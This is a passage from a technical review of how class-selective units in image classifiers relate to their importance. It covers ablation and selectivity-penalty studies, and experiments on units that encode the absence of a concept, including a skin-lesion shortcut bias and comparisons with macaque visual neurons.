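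Kanda and colleagues then looked at 597 selective units in AlexNet's fc6 whose removal had slightly lowered the total loss. Removing one of these units typically raised the loss for its own class and lowered it for the others. The lower loss for the other classes is unsurprising, because the researchers had selected units whose removal lowered the total. The higher loss for the unit's own class is more informative, although both changes were tiny. When they removed many units at once, networks that kept a mixture of selective and unselective units did better than networks that kept only one kind.

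Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, trained small fully connected networks on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, then removed neurons cumulatively, starting from either the highest or the lowest score. One of their scores is the largest KL divergence between a neuron's activations on one class and its activations on all images. If activations are either on or off, a neuron that is on for only one class of ten scores 3.32 bits, and so does one that is off for only one class of ten. This score is the closest in these ablation studies to the absolute value of D, because it counts absence as much as presence.

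High scores usually identified the important neurons within a single layer, at least in ReLU networks without batch normalisation, but not across a whole network. First-layer neurons had low scores, but removing them deprived the later layers of input. Later neurons had high scores, but many were redundant. Pooling the layers therefore hid or reversed the relationship found within each one, an example of Simpson's paradox. A list of the highest D values from all of VGG16 would pool layers in the same way.

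Redundancy also limits what removing one unit can show, because if two units serve the same function, removing either may have no effect. In the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-scoring neurons to destroy classification, although 100 of those neurons were enough for full accuracy.

The layer effect does not explain every disagreement, since Kanda and colleagues found negative correlations within single layers. The number of classes probably also matters. Losing one class out of ten can lower overall accuracy by ten points, while losing one out of 1,000 lowers it by a tenth of a point.

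### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation disrupts a network that learned to work with all its units. It cannot show whether the network needed selective units in the first place, or could have learned to do without them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, addressed this by changing the training objective to

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity index.

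A positive α rewards selectivity, while a negative α penalises it. The average gives equal weight to every convolutional layer. Twenty networks were trained at each value of α and compared with networks trained at α = 0.

| Network and dataset | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | no clear change |
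| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | no clear change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20-fold | about −2 points |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | −0.5 points |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | about −1 point |

In ResNet18, the best setting lowered the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%. High selectivity in single units is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good classification.

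A network could reduce the selectivity of single units, as the penalty requires, but keep the same selectivity in combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that the penalty reduced their selectivity too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. In those layers, class information apparently remained available in combinations of units even when single units were less selective.

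These results do not carry over directly to D, because a network's selectivity index can fall without D falling. If a unit has a mean activation of 2 on its strongest class and 1 on the others, its index is 0.33. Adding 10 to all its activations reduces the index to 0.04 but leaves D unchanged. Leavitt and Morcos found larger differences between penalised and ordinary networks than such shifts could produce, so the shifts were not the only change. But we can't tell how much D fell without measuring it.

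The penalty also barely affects units that are inactive for only one class, because their selectivity index is already very low. Networks with low average selectivity may therefore still contain many units whose inactivity indicates a particular class.

### The early rise in selectivity

It is puzzling that networks learn selectivity if they can do without much of it. Ranadive and colleagues looked for the reason early in training, when selectivity in ResNet-50 rises sharply and then falls in all but the last of the network's four blocks of layers. Most of the rise happens within the first 2,000 batches of images.

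In the first experiment, channels were ablated at different stages of training. In the first and third blocks, removing the most selective channels did more damage in the early epochs than later, while the damage from removing random channels stayed about the same. This trend was less clear in the second block. Even in the early epochs, however, removing random channels did more damage than removing selective ones in all three blocks. Selective channels mattered more than random ones only in the last block, where this was true throughout training.

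They then penalised selectivity in the first three blocks, using Leavitt and Morcos's method with α = −20. When the penalty started at the beginning of training, accuracy fell and had not recovered after 60 epochs. When it started after one to five epochs, the networks did almost as well as networks trained without it. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs didn't help. ResNet18 and ResNet34 also did worse with the penalty from the beginning than from five epochs on, although the early rise in selectivity in these smaller networks occurred only in the last two blocks.

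The conflict with Leavitt and Morcos is partly due to the strength of the penalty. At α = −1, the best setting for ResNet18 in the earlier study, the penalty had little effect on ResNet-50 no matter when it started. Starting it early began to harm ResNet-50 at α = −5 and clearly harmed it at −10 and −20.

Ranadive and colleagues describe the first epoch as a critical period, but the damage from missing the early rise is reversible. When they switched the penalty off after four epochs, the network caught up by epoch 20.

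The penalty might also be strong enough to disrupt a network with random initial weights for reasons unrelated to the usefulness of selectivity. With α = −20, an average selectivity index of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, nearly as much as the classification loss from random guessing among 1,000 classes (ln 1,000, or 6.9). Applying an equally strong penalty to some other property would help to show whether the disruption comes from the loss of selectivity or from the strength of the penalty.

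It is still unclear why early selectivity might help. Ranadive and colleagues found that the outputs of early and late blocks are very similar during the first epochs. They suggest that class-selective features in early layers could then pass almost directly to the output and serve as crude shortcuts until the network learns something better.

### Experiments from 2026

Recent work on other kinds of network supports the finding that selective units matter for their own classes. Kawamura and colleagues switched off neurons specific to a pair of classes in an audio transformer. Switching off 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz, or 22 shared by angry and happy speech, reduced accuracy on those classes more than switching off random neurons did. In the speech test, accuracy on the other emotions changed only slightly.

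*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports a similar result for faces. Suppressing the 10% of units most selective for faces impaired the model's face recognition, while suppressing units selective for bodies, scenes or objects had little effect on it. Conversely, driving 15% of the face-selective units towards their response to faces made the model report a face for nearly every picture.

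A third study, *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026), found a clear mismatch between neurons' selectivity and their use by the model, though for image noise instead of classes. The model was a vision transformer that reconstructs hidden parts of radar images. Speckle, a grainy noise typical of radar, makes its reconstructions worse. Singh and Krishna gave individual neurons the activations they would have had on a clean version of the image, and measured how much of the lost quality returned.

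Correcting the 36 neurons most selective for speckle made the reconstruction slightly worse. Correcting 64 other neurons, chosen by their estimated effect on the output, recovered 44% of the loss, and 96.5% of this gain remained when Singh and Krishna held the speckle-selective neurons at their noisy values. Correcting the neurons that best detect something may therefore not be a good way to correct its effects.

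### Applying the results to presence and absence

None of these studies ranked units by D, and in AlexNet a unit's highest positive D was almost unrelated to its class selectivity index. Their findings on whether the index predicts damage are therefore weak evidence about D, even for presence. There is even less evidence about absence, because the index mostly does not capture it and zeroing units largely masks its effect.

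The ablation studies also tested image classifiers on the classes they had learned to recognise, while most of the Barcelona survey scored features on other datasets. VGG16 trained on ImageNet has no output for types of wood knot, so removing a feature cannot reduce its accuracy on them. A loss of accuracy could appear only in a new classifier trained on the features, such as an SVM. The size of the loss would depend on whether the experimenter retrained the SVM after removing the feature, because a retrained SVM could compensate by giving more weight to similar features.

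The survey's imagenet dataset could be used to test this directly, because its classes are the network's own. The test would remove the features with the highest D for a class, then those with the lowest, and compare each result with removing random features from the same layer. Setting features to their mean as well as to zero, and counting missed images separately from false alarms, would make it easier to detect any effect of features that characterise the class by their absence.

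## Whether features respond to what is missing from an image

A negative D shows that a feature is weaker on a class than on the rest of the dataset, but not that anything in the images of that class lowers the feature's activation. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) looks for units whose activation falls when a concept is added to an image, and calls this encoded absence. Encoded absence is a causal claim, and D can neither prove it nor rule it out.

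### Weak on a class without being suppressed by it

Suppose a dataset contains images of cars and birds, and a wheel detector is active on every car and zero on every bird. Its D for birds is −1, but only because the bird images contain no wheels. If we paste a bird into the sky above a car, the detector's activation stays the same.

The reverse is also possible. Suppose a unit's activation is

1 + 2 × wheels − people,

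where each word stands for 1 if the picture contains the thing and 0 if it doesn't. In a dataset of bus stops, which have both, and forests, which have neither, the activation is 2 on every bus stop and 1 on every forest. D for bus stops is +1, so the unit marks them by its presence. Yet removing the people from a picture of a bus stop would raise the activation to 3. The unit encodes the absence of people, although it is stronger on the class that contains them.

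Hesse and colleagues write the condition for encoded absence as

f([x, C = 1]) < f([x, C = 0]),

where f is the unit's activation, x is the rest of the image, and C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The condition involves no class labels and no other images, so it does not depend on the dataset as D does. It does depend on x, because a concept may suppress a unit in one picture and have no effect in another.

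A concept here is any family of patterns, named or not, that have the same kind of effect on the unit. This makes the condition easy to meet. Most units in a trained network have some negative weights, so some pattern will usually lower their activation. It is more informative to ask how large the effect is, whether people can recognise the pattern, and whether the effect changes the network's predictions.

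Photographs complicate the test because anything we add to one covers something else. A pasted bird that hid a wheel would lower the wheel detector's activation even if birds do not suppress that detector.

### A negative weight and a positive drive

Hesse and colleagues show how a network can build a unit that encodes an absence. To encode the absence of a dog snout, for example, the unit needs a negative weight from a snout detector in the previous layer and a separate positive contribution to its activation. Without that positive contribution, ReLU would set the unit's output to zero whether or not there was a snout.

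| Snout detector | Negative weight only: relu(−snout) | With a constant drive of 1: relu(1 − snout) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no snout) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (snout) | 0 | 0 |

The drive is a constant here, but it can also be an average over the previous layer or the output of another detector. If the drive is a fur detector, the unit computes relu(fur − snout), so it is active only for fur without a snout.

To see whether training can produce this arrangement, the researchers generated 20,000 pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, each with 8 to 12 pixels in mixtures of red and blue. Half also had one green pixel, and the researchers trained a small CNN to tell the two kinds apart. The CNN had two layers with two 1 × 1 filters each and no constant terms, so any drive had to come from the picture. Training did not always converge, so they ran it five times and kept the best network.

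The "no green pixel" output had a positive weight from a channel that responded to red and blue and a negative weight from one that responded to green. The output averaged 0.22 on pictures without green, and adding a green pixel lowered the average to −0.11.

The output for "green pixel" had the opposite weights, so red and blue pixels suppressed it. These pixels are equally common in both classes, so they carry no information about the class. This example shows that a trained network can encode an absence without any statistical difference between classes. But the toy network is weak evidence about ordinary classifiers, because one of its two classes is defined by an absence.

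### Looking for what suppresses a unit

Two common ways of explaining a unit are poorly suited to finding such effects. Attribution methods give each pixel a positive or negative share of an output. Researchers usually apply these methods to a picture of the class in question, and the methods cannot mark something the picture doesn't contain. Feature visualisation searches for the inputs that activate a unit most, and these will contain little of whatever suppresses it. The Barcelona group interpreted features using the nine crops that activated each one most, which has the same limitation.

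Hesse and colleagues adapt both methods:

- Non-target attribution calculates the pixels' shares in one class's output on images from other classes. For the "no green pixel" output, it gives the green pixel a negative share.
- Minimising feature visualisation looks for the inputs that give a unit its lowest value.

Both calculations had been used before. Some adversarial attacks, which alter an image to make a network misclassify it, use the same gradients as non-target attribution, and earlier researchers had minimised activations. Using the results to identify encoded absences is new.

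The lowest value must be measured before ReLU. If a unit receives a drive of 2 and a suppression of 5, its sum is −3. If it receives neither, its sum is 0. After ReLU both are 0, so a suppressed unit looks the same as one with nothing to respond to.

### Pasting patches into ImageNet photographs

The main experiment used VGG19, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, all trained on ImageNet. For every channel near the end of each network, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 validation images that activated it most, so the activation could fall a long way. They pasted a 48 × 48 patch, which covers less than 5% of a 224 × 224 image, into a random corner of each image and measured the channel's activation again.

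Some patches were random, and others were among the eight that gave the channel its highest or lowest values in a search of the validation images. The table gives averages over all channels.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

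In VGG19, the least activating patches lowered the mean by 2.04, compared with 0.30 for random patches, so covering part of the image explains only a small share of the fall. Larger patches had a larger effect, and at 64 × 64 the mean fell to −0.38 with the least activating patches and to 2.41 with random ones. The transformer's figures are not directly comparable because they are based on the lowest value across the pieces the model divides an image into, rather than the mean.

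The least activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in the transformer. Hesse and colleagues conclude that most channels encode absences, which is reasonable under their broad definition. But every channel has some patch it responds to least, and these counts don't measure how many of those patches contain a recognisable concept.

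The effect on the rest of the network may also be smaller than the fall in the mean suggests. The mean can be −0.38 only if it is taken before ReLU. Strongly negative values at the patch can then lower a VGG19 channel's mean even if its response to the object elsewhere stays the same. ReLU would turn those negative values into zeros, so the next layer would receive much the same input from the patch as from an uninformative corner.

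In ResNet-50, the suppression was strongest at the two ends of the network.

| Group of blocks | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Second | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Third | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Fourth | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Hesse and colleagues suggest that the middle layers build features mainly from things that are present. In the Barcelona survey, however, negative values of D were about as common as positive ones throughout the convolutional layers of VGG16. The networks differ, but we would expect these results if many negative values come from features that have little to respond to.

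### Effects on the network's answers

Ablating a unit that is already inactive reveals little about it, so pasting in a concept that suppresses an active unit is a more direct test. For each validation image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues found the channel that mattered most to the prediction and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches along the image's border. This changed the network's prediction for 84% of the images, compared with 8% for random patches in the same places.

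Suppression probably accounts for less than half of this effect. A patch that suppresses a border collie channel may also show another breed, which adds evidence for that breed. The researchers therefore repeated the test while preventing any neuron's activation from rising above its value on the original image. The least activating patches then changed 8.2% of answers, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Suppression alone has a measurable but modest effect, although the test may underestimate it because it used patches for only one channel per image.

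### What "AND NOT" labels measure

Earlier work also described units by what they do not respond to. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) labelled the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, then searched for a combination of concepts, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that covered nearly the same regions, as measured by intersection over union (IoU).

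One unit received the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged 88 to have a meaningful label. Of these 88 labels, 10 had the form "one thing AND NOT another".

A label containing "NOT blue" does not show that blue suppresses the unit. The unit might respond very strongly to brown water and fairly strongly to blue water. If only brown water reached the top 0.5% of activations, adding "NOT blue" would improve the overlap, even if painting a grey car blue had no effect on the unit.

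Hesse and colleagues tested this on channels whose labels contained NOT, by pasting in patches of the concept that followed it. In VGG19, the mean was 2.53 with random patches and 2.51 with patches of the concept. In ResNet-50, it was 0.15 with both. The labels therefore describe where strong activations occur and do not identify what suppresses them. The same caution applies to the newer method in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), which still calculates AND NOT by comparing masks.

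### Suppression by related classes

To find out what the suppression might be for, Hesse and colleagues examined ResNet-50 channels that accounted for at least 5% of the attribution for some class. For each channel, they compared the patches of that class that activated it most with the patches from the whole validation set that activated it least. Channels that responded to parts of one class were often suppressed by parts of a closely related class. One channel important for border collies, for example, was suppressed by patches of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. If a border collie's snout is hidden, the absence of Leonberger features can still help identify the dog.

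This evidence is qualitative, and the researchers did not count how many channels follow the pattern. They show three channels, and for each they hand-picked three of the eight least activating patches to make the pictures easier to interpret. The full sets for two of the channels show that several different concepts suppress them. As a check, ResNet-50 classified at least one patch for each channel as a related class, such as "German shepherd".

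Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also expected absence to matter most among similar classes, but their reason was that most such classes share features that a few lack, which requires no suppression. They expected this pattern to be much rarer in a broad collection such as ImageNet, where Hesse and colleagues found their examples.

The two kinds of absence can differ greatly for the same channel. Suppose a channel's value before ReLU is 2 on border collies, −3 on Leonbergers and 0 on the other 118 breeds in stanforddogs, and that each breed has the same number of pictures. Before ReLU, D for Leonbergers is −1. After ReLU, the channel is zero on every breed except border collies, and D for Leonbergers is −1/119, or about −0.01. Under the Barcelona measure, the channel would count as uninformative about Leonbergers, even though they are the only breed that suppresses it.

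Either mechanism could explain the fc7 unit's weak response to dull-coloured water birds. Pasting open water into pictures that activate the unit would help show whether water suppresses it.

### A missing patch as a sign of cancer

An encoded absence can also become a harmful shortcut. In the ISIC collection of skin-lesion photographs, coloured patches often appear beside benign lesions, and a classifier may learn to use them. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this bias by adding an artificial coloured patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. They used 1,168 training and 524 test images, with equal numbers of each kind, and trained a variant of ResNet-50 in three ways:

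- with no correction;
- with a penalty on any influence of the patch on the "benign" output (presence correction);
- with a penalty on its influence on both the "benign" and the "malignant" outputs (presence and absence correction).

The table shows the percentage of images that each model classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

| Correction | Benign, with patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch |
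|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 4 | 99 | 0 |
| Presence | 96 | 66 | 88 | 17 |
| Presence and absence | 91 | 74 | 88 | 43 |

Without correction, the model classified images almost entirely by the patch. Presence correction helped, but adding a patch to malignant lesions still reduced accuracy from 88% to 17%. In the attribution maps, the patch still had a strong negative influence on the "malignant" output, which suggests that accuracy fell because the model was using the absence of a patch as evidence of cancer.

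Penalising this influence as well raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch to 43%. That is still 45 points lower than without a patch, so much of the bias remains. Hesse and colleagues consider the bias removed because the model's average accuracy on images without patches, 81%, equals that of a model trained on unbiased data, but this comparison doesn't test how the model reacts to a patch.

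Correcting both outputs also worked better than correcting presence alone when only half of the training images carried the bias. On test images with the bias reversed, average accuracy was 41% without correction, 46% with presence correction and 64% with both. The advantage was smaller for a vision transformer trained on the fully biased images, which reached 56% with presence correction and 60% with both.

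### Neurons that fire below their baseline

Neuroscientists have found neurons in the visual cortex that some images excite and others suppress, although this does not show that CNN features behave the same way. Many of these neurons fire at a moderate rate even when the animal sees a blank grey screen, so an image can raise or lower their firing rate. Comparing a neuron's response to an image with this baseline distinguishes a suppressed neuron from one with nothing to respond to, a difference that the output of a ReLU unit does not show.

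In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2026) recorded from neurons in macaque V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and V4, an intermediate one. They trained networks called digital twins to predict each neuron's responses, then used them to screen 1.2 million images. Many neurons were excited by one visual feature and suppressed by a different one. They found the same pattern in mice.

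They also checked the predictions against recorded responses to 75 test images in V1 and 150 in V4. For neurons with graded responses, the image with the lowest predicted response usually produced firing below baseline. For neurons that were nearly silent on most images, the twins could not predict which image would produce the weakest response.

The V4 results are less certain because the twins predicted only 205 of 394 neurons well enough to include. One reviewer saw this as a reason to doubt them and noted that suppression by particular images was already known. In reply, Franke and colleagues attributed the weaker fit to the complexity of V4 and softened their claim to have ruled out effects of contrast.

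In a follow-up, *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) tested whether words can describe the suppressing features. A language model summarised the 15 images that activated each neuron least, and an image generator produced new pictures from the summary. In V4, these pictures put 97.6% of neurons below the 5th percentile of their responses to natural images. In V1, they did so for only 56%, perhaps because V1's simpler patterns are harder to put into words. Lad and colleagues measured the responses in digital twins, not in live animals.

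Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, tested such images in two live macaques, recording from V4. They used models of the neurons to choose, from 500,000 images, those with the highest and lowest predicted responses, which they call preferred and anti-preferred images. In a later session, the typical neuron's median response to its preferred images was at the 98.5th percentile of its responses to random images, and its median response to its anti-preferred images was at the 5.5th. The anti-preferred images also reduced firing below the level for a grey screen.

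### Where network units differ from V4 neurons

Gondur and colleagues also compared the skewness of the neurons' responses with that of units in ResNet50. Skewness is near 0 when responses extend equally far in both directions and near 2 when there is one long upper tail. The median was 0.87 for 219 V4 neurons, 2.06 for units in a middle layer after ReLU, and 4.43 in a late layer.

Volunteers then predicted which of two images would produce the larger response, with feedback after each of 100 pairs. The test covered ten model V4 neurons and ten units from a middle layer of ResNet50. Before starting, volunteers saw preferred images, anti-preferred images, a mixture of both, or no images.

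For the model neurons, volunteers did best after seeing both preferred and anti-preferred images, and either kind alone helped little. For the ResNet50 units, preferred images alone worked as well as both kinds together, but accuracy dropped with anti-preferred images alone. Volunteers apparently found no useful common theme in the images that activated a network unit least.

This does not contradict the patch experiment, because a pattern can suppress a unit even if people don't recognise the pattern. The layer may also matter, since the ResNet50 units in the human test came from the third group of blocks, where Hesse and colleagues found much weaker suppression than in the fourth.

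Low values in ResNet50 still carried some information about objects. In another test, Gondur and colleagues trained a classifier on either complete responses or only the part above a threshold. The classifier needed 2.5 times as many model V4 neurons to reach the same accuracy with only the upper part, and 1.6 times as many units when it used ResNet50 responses before ReLU. If the lower part had been uninformative, the classifier would have needed about the same number in both cases.
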